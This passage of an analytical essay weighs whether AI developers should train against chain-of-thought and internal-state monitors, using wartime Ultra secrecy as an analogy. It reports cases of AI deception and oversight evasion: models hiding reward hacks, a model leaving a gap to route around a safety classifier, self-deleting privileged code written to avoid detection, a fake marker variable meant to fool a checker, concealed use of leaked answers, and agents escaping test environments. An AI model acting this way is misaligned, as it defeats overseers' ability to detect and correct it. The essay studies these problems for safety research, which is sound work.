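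While the Allies waited for a cover story, a U-boat they had located could move away or sink a ship. Historians have no good count of these delays, or of the targets commanders chose not to attack, because attacks that never happened left few records.

People who did not know the source of the intelligence could also give it too little weight. Sir Arthur Harris, the head of RAF Bomber Command, was not cleared for Ultra and received some of its information without knowing where it came from. After D-Day his superiors directed him to bomb German oil installations, partly because excellent intelligence showed how badly the attacks were hurting Germany. Harris dismissed such targets as a "panacea" and preferred to bomb cities. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that his ignorance of the source shaped this attitude. But Harris had strong opinions about bombing in any case, and clearance might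 not have changed his mind.

The Admiralty's restrictions had caused worse problems in the First World War. On the night after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, its codebreakers read signals that showed the German fleet's route home, but they were not allowed to send this information directly to the British commander at sea. The operations staff were allowed to, but they did not understand its importance, and the Germans escaped. In the Second World War, the Admiralty's intelligence centre could communicate directly with ships and fleets, which Beesly regarded as an enormous benefit.

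The best-known story of harm caused by Ultra's secrecy is false. Frederick Winterbotham, who had supervised the Special Liaison Units, claimed in 1974 that Churchill knew in advance about the German raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940 and let it happen to protect Ultra. R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, and several other veterans and historians have rejected this. The British had learned from Ultra that a major raid was coming and that there were three possible targets, including London and Coventry. They identified the target only late that afternoon, when they detected the radio beams that would guide the bombers, and their countermeasures failed. Churchill had set out for the country, but he turned back when he heard that London might be the target, and watched for the bombers from the Air Ministry roof. He would hardly have done this if he had known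 that they were going to Coventry. The British could also act on the beams without revealing Ultra, so they did not face the choice as Winterbotham described it.

### Weighing an attack against the source

A simple calculation shows why commanders accepted delays and sometimes let targets go. The numbers are illustrative, not historical estimates. Let *g* be the gain from an attack, *p* the chance that it exposes the source, and *V* the value the source would have over the rest of the war:

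net value = g − p × V

Suppose that sinking a convoy is worth 1 and the source's remaining value is 60.

| Choice | Gain | Risk of exposure | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without cover | 1 | 5% | 3 | −2 |
| Attack with cover | 1 | 0.5% | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Attack with cover after a delay | 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Let the convoy pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The commander should attack if he has cover, even if arranging it lets some of the ships escape, and hold back if he doesn't. For a convoy worth 1, the break-even risk is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 per cent.

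The result depends on whose losses the commander counts. If his own front accounts for only 6 of the 60, the loss from attacking without cover seems to him to be 0.3, which leaves him a net gain of 0.7, but the Allies as a whole have a net loss of 2.

Small risks also accumulate: if each covered attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the source, 100 of them have about a 39 per cent chance of exposing it at least once. The table's figure for each attack already includes its share of this risk, provided that repeated lucky sightings do not raise the chance of exposure.

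*p* is the hardest number to estimate. The Allies could look for signs of alarm in German messages, but they could not measure how close an investigator had come to the truth. The calculation also assumes that exposure would destroy all of the source's value. ARCOS nearly did that for Soviet diplomatic traffic, but after the sinkings of March 1944 the Allies lost timely access to some messages and kept most of the rest. If exposure would destroy only a third of the source's value, the attack without cover would break even.

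## The case for never training on the signals used for checking

A wartime commander could act on Ultra once he had a cover story to hide the source. Some researchers and writers want a stricter rule for AI training. Under it, developers could read a model's reasoning and internal states and investigate what they find, but could never let those readings affect the reward, even if doing so seemed to improve the model's behavior.

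### A warning and a prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the core of the argument in 2022, before developers had reasoning models. It is point 27 in his list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, a revised version of which is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky wrote that training a system against "a detector of unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts that conflict with what its makers want, partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

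Yudkowsky did not claim that all of the pressure goes into concealment, or estimate how much does, and much of the later disagreement is about that share. He also expected little from a detector that still worked. In the preceding point, he argued that even if developers knew a moderately capable system was planning to kill them, they would not know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. On his view, keeping the detector out of training means developers can still be warned of a problem they don't know how to fix.

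The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the warning into a prohibition. A model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can analyse M with a technique T. His rule is "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." For a coding model, X is the finished program and the actions that produced it, M is the chain of thought or the activations, and T is the monitor or probe that reads them. Developers need T to find out when the model is misbehaving. He argued that training on T teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer detect misbehaviour in the cases where they most need to.

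Mowshowitz also interprets the rule broadly, applying it to any use of the monitor's findings that changes this model or another one. Keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward satisfies only the letter of the rule. He repeats a joke by the researcher davidad, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks the training signal and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. On this reading, engineers who learn of a faulty test from a model's reasoning and then repair the test have applied a little pressure to the reasoning. Mowshowitz doesn't tell them to leave the test broken, but he calls such bits of pressure "precious" and wants developers to use them wisely. In effect, he limits indirect uses rather than banning them.

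### Why unrewarded reasoning can be frank

The prohibition makes sense only if reasoning that nobody has trained to look good can reveal something. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it might. The paper's 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Before reasoning models, people could ask a chatbot to think step by step, but training had shaped all of its output, including those steps, to look helpful and harmless. The steps were therefore weak evidence of anything else. Developers can train a reasoning model by grading only the result. Training still changes the reasoning, but only because some reasoning leads to better results. Korbak and colleagues compare this with the way training changes activations. Both the reasoning and the activations may contain information that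 training penalizes in the output, such as an intention to cheat.

They give two reasons why this information might appear in the text. The first is necessity. Nearly all frontier models use a network design called the Transformer, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result computed in a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes something down and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, much as a person doing long division needs paper. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without writing it.

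Penalizing frank reasoning most directly threatens a model's propensity to reason openly, because the model can drop the frank remarks and still do the task. Monitoring is better protected, though not completely, when the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. Even then, it might use words in a sense no reader could recover, or write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms always require long reasoning.

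They call this opportunity fragile and ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version. But they are much more cautious about prohibitions than Mowshowitz, and do not endorse an absolute ban. If direct supervision of the reasoning made a model much better aligned and reduced monitorability only slightly, they think a developer might reasonably accept that. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought as it is could rule out such methods.

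### How a penalty reaches the reasoning

The strict view rests on how RL assigns credit. Call the task x, the pieces of text (tokens) in the reasoning z₁, z₂ and so on, and the tokens of the answer or action y₁, y₂ and so on. The model gives each token a probability π that depends on everything before it. The usual RL methods for language models are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's numbers in this direction:

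∇J = E[(R − b) × (Σ ∇ log π(zₜ) + Σ ∇ log π(yₜ))]

J is the average reward the model earns, and E means an average over many attempts. R is the reward for one attempt, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for attempts at the same task. Each ∇ log π term is the change to the model's parameters that would make one token more likely. The first sum covers the reasoning and the second covers the answer, and the same factor, R − b, multiplies both. Training therefore makes all of an attempt's tokens, including the reasoning, more likely if the attempt earns more than the baseline and less likely if it earns less.

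So RL affects the reasoning even when the grader never reads it. Adding a monitor to the reward changes which reasoning gets reinforced. Suppose three attempts at the programming task all pass the tests, and the penalty λ is 0.5.

| Attempt | Task score | Flag | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty | R − b with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.17 |
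| Skips the tests and writes that it will | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Skips the tests after bland remarks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.17 |

Without the penalty, all three attempts score the same as the baseline, so training on this batch doesn't favor bland remarks over a confession. Adding the penalty makes every token of the confession less likely and reinforces the honest attempt and the quiet cheat equally.

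In practice, honest work and cheating would rarely have the same average reward, because cheating is usually easier. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40 per cent of the time and a cheat always passes, and ignore false alarms. Honest work then has an average reward of 0.4. If the monitor flags a fraction f of the cheats and each flag subtracts λ from the reward, cheating has an average reward of 1 − λf. With λ at 1, honest work has the higher average only if the monitor catches more than 60 per cent of the cheats. Doubling λ to 2 lowers that threshold to 30 per cent.

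That supports a heavy penalty only if the detection rate f is fixed, and f changes as training changes how the model writes. Each drop of 0.1 in f raises the reward for cheating by 0.1 × λ. Doubling the penalty λ therefore lowers the reward for cheating at any given detection rate, but also doubles what a cheating model gains by becoming harder to read.

A particular model may still never learn to conceal its cheating, because RL can reinforce only behavior that appears in the model's attempts. Mowshowitz argues that fooling the monitor earns the most reward but is harder to find than giving up the hack, so a little pressure may produce real improvement before more pressure leads to concealment. He interpreted OpenAI's 2025 experiments as following that order. If he is right, a penalty that seems to work in a short trial may not keep working in a longer one.

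### What a clean reading is worth

The rule's defenders accept that training against a monitor may remove some misconduct. But they argue that it may still leave the developer worse off, because the developer can no longer trust the monitor when it finds nothing. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the models a developer trains are bad, in the sense that they would misbehave in some serious way. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the good ones. Now suppose that the developer trains against the monitor. This halves the share of bad models to 10 per cent, but the monitor catches only 10 per cent of those that remain. For every 1,000 models:

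| | Monitor kept out of training | Monitor used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 200 | 100 |
| Bad models the monitor flags | 180 | 10 |
| Bad models that pass | 20 | 90 |
| Good models the monitor flags | 40 | 45 |
| Good models that pass | 760 | 855 |
| Chance that a passing model is bad | 2.6% | 9.5% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. If b is the share of bad models, d the share of them that the monitor catches and a the false-alarm rate, then:

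P(bad, given a clean reading) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

The share of models with a clean reading that are bad is 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%, in the first case and 0.09 / 0.945, or about 9.5%, in the second. Out of 1,000 models, a developer that releases only those with a clean reading would release 20 bad ones in the first case and 90 in the second, even though training has halved the number of bad models in the second case.

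Training on the monitor's signal also makes a flag weaker evidence that a model is bad. In the first case, 180 of the 220 flagged models are bad, or 82 per cent, so a flag justifies an expensive investigation. After training, only 10 of the 55 flagged models are bad, so investigators would spend most of their time on false alarms.

The developer would see flags fall from 220 to 55. If it assumed that the monitor still caught 90 per cent of bad models, it would conclude from the 55 flags that about 0.6 per cent of its models were bad. The true figure is 10 per cent, but the developer could not discover the error from the monitor's output alone.

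The result depends heavily on how far detection falls. If training halves the share of bad models and the monitor still catches 77.5 per cent of them, a clean reading is as reliable as before. Above that figure, training against the monitor makes a clean reading more reliable. If detection falls to 10 per cent, training has to cut the share of bad models from 20 per cent to about 2.7 per cent to make up for it. Someone who thinks that detection usually survives training, or that training removes nearly all of the misconduct, can accept the calculation and still reject the rule.

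The comparison also assumes that the developer is able and willing to reject models. Under the strict rule, the developer rejects 220 of every 1,000, and 40 of those have nothing wrong with them. A company that trains a few large models a year, each at great expense, will find it hard to shelve one because of a flag.

### The temptation to break the rule

Mowshowitz expects developers to face constant pressure to train on the reasoning, for reasons unrelated to catching cheats. Training away bad thoughts makes a model look better immediately, while much of the long-term harm will fall on other people. Each token of reasoning also costs money, so developers want to shorten it. He worries about methods that move the thinking out of text altogether, but not much about mild shortening.

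He thinks the biggest problem is that users like to read the reasoning. A company that shows it to them will want it to be presentable, which means training the model to leave things out. He suggests two ways to avoid this. The model could first write a short hidden chain of thought that determines only whether the question and the full reasoning are safe to show. Or a separate program could read the reasoning, pass it on whole if it is safe, and otherwise give the user a partial summary. Either way, the developer doesn't have to train the original reasoning to be presentable. Korbak and colleagues saw the same conflict but made no recommendation on whether to show reasoning to users, who might notice and report problems.

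Competition could make the rule still harder to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed OpenAI's 2025 advice but predicted that companies would find ways to improve performance by letting models reason in something other than readable language. Executives would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind or reach an agreement with their rivals, and he expected most to choose the first. Mowshowitz is less sure, because he thinks customers will pay for reliability, which gives a company selfish reasons to spend a good deal more on computing to get reasoning it can check. He says he would rather have one employee he could count on than three he had to watch. His argument works best for misconduct that hurts the customer, since a company has less to gain from preventing harm to everyone else.

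### What developers have said they will do

OpenAI's advice in 2025 was milder than Mowshowitz's rule. Its researchers recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to the reasoning of frontier models, but hoped that later research would find a way to train on it without the drawbacks. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, said at the time that Anthropic had stated the same policy.

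OpenAI has since described a firmer policy for itself in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. The company maintains a policy against directly grading chains of thought while it trains reasoning models, for the reason illustrated in the table of three attempts. It kept this policy after discovering that some runs had broken it by accident.

The rule became part of a larger set of safeguards on 28 September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called this standard aspirational because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

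One of OpenAI's guidelines is titled "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it means that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also wants developers to tune their graders so that models lose reward when they try to exploit the test environment. A grader can follow both instructions. It can penalize a model for switching off the tests, but it has to find the evidence in what the model did, not in what it wrote beforehand. In Mowshowitz's notation, this is training on X, and it gives up some accuracy.

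The guidelines are narrower than Mowshowitz's rule in other respects. They cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. The instruction to graders concerns reasoning text, whereas he would also forbid training on probes or any other reading of the model's internal states. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that full compliance would put the industry far ahead of where it was, but would still not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

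OpenAI still reads the reasoning that it keeps from graders. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system that the company announced on 29 October 2026. During frontier RL runs, a reviewer model examines an agent's reasoning and actions at the end of each turn. If something looks suspicious, a second agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. People can then step in before the problem grows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the following month, adds that the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

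The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the European Union's code of practice such reports go to the EU's AI Office. A reporting duty lets outsiders see monitorability decline, but it doesn't forbid the training that might cause it.

### Why the rule is no cure-all

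Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher and one of Korbak's co-authors, agreed in 2025 that developers would probably do better not to optimize against chains of thought, but he worried that people were treating this as a "panacea". He pointed out in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can keep its deception out of its reasoning. It can do this without a training penalty if it has some understanding of its situation. It could get that understanding from public discussion of CoT monitoring, much of which will end up in future models' training data.

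OpenAI's more recent tests suggest that models now have part of this ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of the Astra class, its most capable in September 2026, could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Those findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show whether it would do so uninstructed. OpenAI saw no sign that the models hid messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and it thought the risk might be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. In its alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

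Monitorability can also decline while a developer follows the rule. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines two rough indicators of it: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models did better without written reasoning when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. RL and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the reasoning. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", in an essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

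Suppose the developer in the earlier calculation keeps the monitor out of training, so 20 per cent of models are still bad, but more capable models have cut the monitor's detection rate from 90 to 50 per cent. A model that the monitor clears then has an 11.6 per cent chance of being bad, which is worse than the 9.5 per cent when the developer broke the rule. A developer that relies on the rule therefore has to keep measuring how well its monitor detects bad models, for instance by testing it on models deliberately made to misbehave.

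The decline weakens the case for the strict view in one way, because a check that is losing its value anyway is worth less sacrifice, and a developer might be more tempted to use it in training while it still works. But the remaining period may also be the best chance to learn how training shapes what models aim for, and Kokotajlo considers that research the main benefit of leaving the reasoning alone. Mowshowitz himself does not expect the period to last. He advises developers to plan as if a capable enough model will work out that someone is reading its notes.

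## The case for training on some signals and keeping others back

The strict rule keeps a monitor accurate by limiting what a developer may do with its findings. Some researchers think this gives up too much. A monitor can identify exactly the conduct that a developer wants to remove, and running it achieves little if nobody may act on what it finds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that a developer with a working detector can use it to study ways of preventing or removing misconduct, and might even train against it. People who hold this middle view want developers to use some signals in training and keep others only for checking.

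### A tentative argument for dividing signals

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, makes this case, though its author calls the conclusion a "weak current guess". The argument starts from the fact that developers already train on proxies, measurable stand-ins for the conduct they want. A judge's rating of an answer and a monitor's verdict on the reasoning behind it are both proxies. The author thinks training on ratings has worked fairly well so far, since current models are mostly helpful and honest. On this view, developers can't avoid training on proxies, so they have to decide which ones to use.

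Like supporters of the strict view, the author worries about concealment, so the post doesn't recommend simply penalizing a model whenever its reasoning looks bad. The author prefers that a judge describe the misconduct in general terms, so that the developer can draw a principle from the description and teach the model to reason about it. The author would usually not deploy a model caught scheming, which means secretly working against the people who run it.

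The post is less firm about holding signals back. The author says it "may be very important" to reserve some detectors for evaluation, but thinks a developer might safely train against all of them if they were diverse enough. The evidence for this is a few experiments in which accurate or combined monitors seemed to make models more honest.

Readers objected most to that last suggestion. One replied that a developer can tell only from a held-out test whether training has produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The researcher Bronson Schoen, whom the post quotes, had made a related point. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one that trains on the reasoning can still check the internal states. If it trains on the internal states too, it has nothing left to check. The author answered that people can also judge a training method by thinking it through,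 and that parents don't avoid teaching their children good behaviour just to keep a test in reserve. But a developer would still have to test whether its set of detectors is diverse enough, and it would need a detector outside the set for that.

### What each response reveals to the model

A developer that receives a flag can respond in several ways, which differ in how much of the monitor's verdict reaches the model.

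The most cautious response is to read the signal and report it without training the model on it, which leaves the monitor as accurate as it was. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests keeping some models that scheme detectably, both to show other companies and governments that the risk is real and to help estimate how often later models might scheme undetected. But reporting doesn't improve the model, and it may not persuade anyone to act. One reason, given in Redwood's title, is that people outside the field may not accept a reading of a model's internal states as evidence unless the model also does something visibly wrong.

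A developer can also stop a run or discard the finished model, then train another. The new model's parameters contain nothing learned from the monitor's verdict on the old one, but the monitor still affects which model is kept, which is a form of selection.

Suppose that a developer trains 20 candidate models. Four are sound, 14 are openly bad, meaning that the monitor catches them, and two are covertly bad, meaning that it doesn't. If the developer discards the 14 flagged models, six remain, and two of those are covertly bad. The share of bad models falls from 80 to 33 per cent, but the share of covertly bad models rises from 10 to 33 per cent. No model has become any better at hiding. The covert ones are simply a larger part of a smaller group. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* gives the general formula:

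P(covert, after removal) = P(covert) / [P(sound) + P(covert)]

With these numbers, a developer that releases a candidate at random is safer if it discards the flagged ones first, unless a covertly bad model does more than three times as much harm as an openly bad one. A covertly bad model might well do that much harm, because a developer can guard against misconduct it can see.

Training against the monitor could be much better or much worse than discarding. The table shows both extremes for the same 20 models, assuming that training doesn't change the sound models or the covertly bad ones.

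| Response to the flags | Sound | Openly bad | Covertly bad | Covert share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 2 | 10% |
| Discard the flagged models | 4 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Train, and all 14 learn to hide | 4 | 0 | 16 | 80% |
| Train, and all 14 become sound | 18 | 0 | 2 | 10% |

Training gives a lower covert share than discarding only if fewer than a third of the 14 learn to hide. To keep the share at its original 10 per cent, all 14 would have to become sound. The scheming-monitor post expresses this as a condition on R, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of sound to covertly bad models:

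R ≥ 1 + P(openly bad) / P(sound)

Here R must be at least 4.5, which takes the ratio from 2:1 to 9:1. This threshold rises as the monitor flags more candidates. According to the post, this is because the additional examples of misconduct specify more precisely which kinds the monitor can detect. The result is counterintuitive, because more examples ought also to make it easier to teach a model what to avoid.

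In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott argued for discarding models that fail a misalignment test rather than training them to pass it. He imagined a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If she stops people in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, those who can do it probably speak French. If she puts the sentence on a poster first, anyone can look up the translation. Discarding models is like stopping people without warning, and training on the test is like putting up the poster. In his numerical example, only 10 per cent of training methods produce an aligned model, and the test judges 90 per cent of models correctly. Discarding every model that fails gives a 50 per cent chance that the one kept is aligned. He assumes that a bad model needs only a tiny change to pass, so training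 on the test probably leaves the chance at about 10 per cent.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that a test a finished model can easily fake might still shape a much weaker model early in training, before it can fake anything. Training on the test would then raise the share of sound models, which could outweigh the damage to the test.

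A third response is to repair the task. If a monitor shows that a model passed by editing the tests, engineers can lock the test files and continue training without adding the monitor's verdict to the reward. Editing the tests then stops earning reward, whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning. But engineers can repair only the faults they know about, and exploits that the model never mentions may go on earning rewards. Repeated repairs therefore still apply some of the selection pressure that concerns Mowshowitz, though much less than a penalty would.

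Developers sometimes drop the flagged attempts instead and train on the rest. This filtering exposes training to more of the monitor's verdict than a repair does, though it looks gentler than a penalty. Suppose the model makes four attempts at the programming task, which are an honest pass, a cheat it announces, a cheat it keeps quiet about and an honest failure. Without a monitor, the three passes score 1 and the failure scores 0, so the average is 0.75 and training reinforces all three passes equally. If the developer drops the announced cheat, the average of the rest falls to 0.67. Training then no longer reinforces the announced cheat, but it reinforces the quiet one slightly more than before.

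The most informative response is to train on one monitor and keep an independent one out of training. Because the model receives the first monitor's verdicts over thousands of attempts, the developer has to assume that this monitor is no longer a reliable check. The second monitor then shows whether the training worked. In the last two rows of the table, the first monitor flags nothing, so its results don't distinguish the two cases. Suppose a second monitor catches half of the covertly bad models, regardless of how they hide from the first, and raises no false alarms. It would flag about eight of the 20 models if training had taught them to hide, and about one if training had made them sound.

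This works only if the two monitors fail in different ways. Two language models reading the same reasoning with similar instructions would probably miss the same things. One reader of the scheming-monitor post doubted that developers have enough independent monitors to try this yet, since probes and other interpretability tools are still too weak. Keeping the second monitor's verdicts out of the reward may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on a model's outputs can still make its reasoning look safer than it is.

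### How Anthropic divides its signals

Anthropic described a division of this kind in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic compares its method to the usual machine learning practice of splitting data into three parts. Its monitoring during training, its audits and its monitoring of deployed models form a test set, which it doesn't train on or use to try out fixes. When one of these reveals a problem, researchers build a small separate evaluation that recreates it and try out fixes on that. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both.

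For example, Anthropic found that a model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The researchers traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so they could still use those requests to test whether the fix had worked.

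Early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed a more serious problem. The model sometimes gave itself access it shouldn't have had, or destroyed things to get around an obstacle. Anthropic added training tasks that tempted the model to do this and penalized it when it did. A model that is penalized for such conduct but rewarded for success has an incentive to hide the conduct. These tasks removed much of that incentive by giving no reward for finishing the work.

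Anthropic also tested how much worse its training monitor would perform if a model could learn from it. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught so that they were harder to detect. With one attempt and no feedback, all of the rewritten hacks were still rated a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent avoided that rating. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. That is a fair point only while the monitor stays out of training. RL would give a model far more than 50 attempts, although the model would normally see only a score and not the monitor's explanation.

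### What the internal readings of Mythos Preview showed

The system card for the same model, a report on its abilities and risks, contains some of the best evidence for keeping more than one channel. Anthropic's researchers compared what the model wrote with two kinds of readings from its activations. The first came from a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into many "features", each of which tends to be active when the model processes a particular concept. The researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The second kind of reading came from an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model that they trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

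In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a gap in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither. A monitor reading only the text might well have missed this. But according to the verbalizer, the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features represented the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

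In another case, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it put code in a configuration file to run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards, and wrote a comment giving the plausible reason that this would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". The written record also contained a hint of this, because the model had called its own approach "sneaky".

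*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, describes a clearer mismatch. The model used macros in a task that ruled them out, then added a variable named "No_macro_used" to its script and set it to true. The variable did nothing except perhaps mislead an automated checker that searched for such a marker. The verbalizer described a trick to hide intent from code-checking programs, but the chain of thought didn't mention one.

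The model's reasoning was more revealing in a fourth case. The model accidentally found the answer to a task in records it had been told not to read, and submitted it without disclosing this. It also widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing in its reasoning that the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A CoT monitor could have caught that without the internal readings.

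The internal readings also suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so. During automated audits, the verbalizer or the model's own words showed awareness of being tested in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, and in most of those the model hadn't mentioned it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported a figure of about 29 per cent of transcripts, which appears to count separate conversations in which at least one turn showed unspoken awareness. In about 2,700 turns of real internal use, the researchers found such awareness in only seven. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, and a developer reading only the CoT would not know to discount the result. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on the scenarios that most often produced this awareness.

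These findings come from early versions of the model, and Anthropic hasn't seen the cover-ups in the final one. The verbalizer can invent details, and a separate probe for test awareness agreed with it only weakly. Training may also have influenced the CoT, since a technical error exposed it to reward code in about 8 per cent of RL episodes. Still, the internal readings revealed things that the text left out, although the text alone would have been enough in the case of the leaked answer. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed, but never used the features as a direct training signal. If it had, low feature activity in the permissions case would have been much harder to interpret.

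### What holding signals back costs

The most direct loss from keeping a signal out of training is the improvement that training on it would have produced. OpenAI's experiments with a chain-of-thought penalty suggest that some of this improvement can be real, at least at first. The loss matters most for misconduct that is common and does a little harm each time, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A commenter on the scheming-monitor post argued that developers gain little from watching the same failure repeatedly. If they trained it away, they could rely on the model more, including for safety research.

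A developer that refuses quick fixes must also tolerate faults it knows about. Anthropic says it has deliberately left some in place, including a tendency towards whistleblowing, because it hasn't done enough work on their causes to fix them in a principled way. Anthropic took several months to develop a remedy for models that resorted to blackmail in tests. Training directly on those tests would probably have been faster, but they would then have been a poor guide to how the model behaved in other situations.

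Discarding models wastes computing power. In the example of 20 candidates, six pass the monitor, so a developer would need 3.3 runs on average to get one that passes. If a large future run costs $10 billion, the figure used in the reply to MacDermott, the developer would spend about $33 billion, including $23 billion on discarded models. The true cost could be higher, because a company's training runs tend to be similar and a problem in one may well recur in the next. A company that can afford only one run can't use this method at all. The reply recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training methods work. This is cheaper if the runs are small, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

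Keeping the CoT readable costs money each time someone uses the model. If readable reasoning takes 8,000 tokens and a compressed version would take 5,000, the developer pays 60 per cent more for reasoning on every request.

Commercial pressure for presentable text can also affect reasoning that the developer never shows to users or deliberately trains. Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview's replies to users occasionally contain passages that resemble its private reasoning. Training shapes those replies, so it could also make the private reasoning more user-friendly and less likely to reveal what the model is keeping secret. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the two kinds of writing apart or accept replies that users like less.

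Schoen doubts that companies will accept such drawbacks without clear evidence of harm. He expects them to adopt any technique that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. He thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, and that a company should have a held-out detector it trusts before adopting a technique.

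## The case for using model internals in training

Some researchers think developers should be able to train on a model's internal states, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids. They accept that crude methods could teach a model to fool a probe, but doubt that every method would. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the practice only for systems built differently from today's language models. The leader of a research team at Google DeepMind wants people to study it but does not claim that developers should adopt it. Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, has already trained a model this way and sells software that uses the same approach.

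### Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, starts from human compassion. People feel bad when they see a friend suffering, and also when they only believe that a friend far away is suffering. Byrnes infers that some innate part of the brain reads a person's beliefs and turns certain ones into positive or negative reward. If so, the brain already trains itself on readings of its own internal states, without people losing the ability to recognise that their friends are suffering.

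He explains this by arguing that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them in different ways. In a model that he calls oversimplified, desires are a scoring rule that the brain applies to beliefs:

value of a plan = v · h

Here h is the list of activations that represent the plan and its likely results, and v is a list of learned weights. A plan with a positive value seems attractive. Suppose a woman hears that a friend in another city is in hospital:

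1. The news changes her beliefs, so h now represents the friend as ill.
2. An innate circuit reads h and produces an unpleasant signal.
3. That signal adjusts v, so that plans to help the friend score higher.
4. The signal does not adjust the part of the brain that produces h. Only prediction errors do that, and if she persuaded herself that the friend was well, the next phone call would correct her.

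The reward therefore changes what she wants without directly changing the beliefs that the circuit reads. In Byrnes's phrase, "the loop doesn't close".

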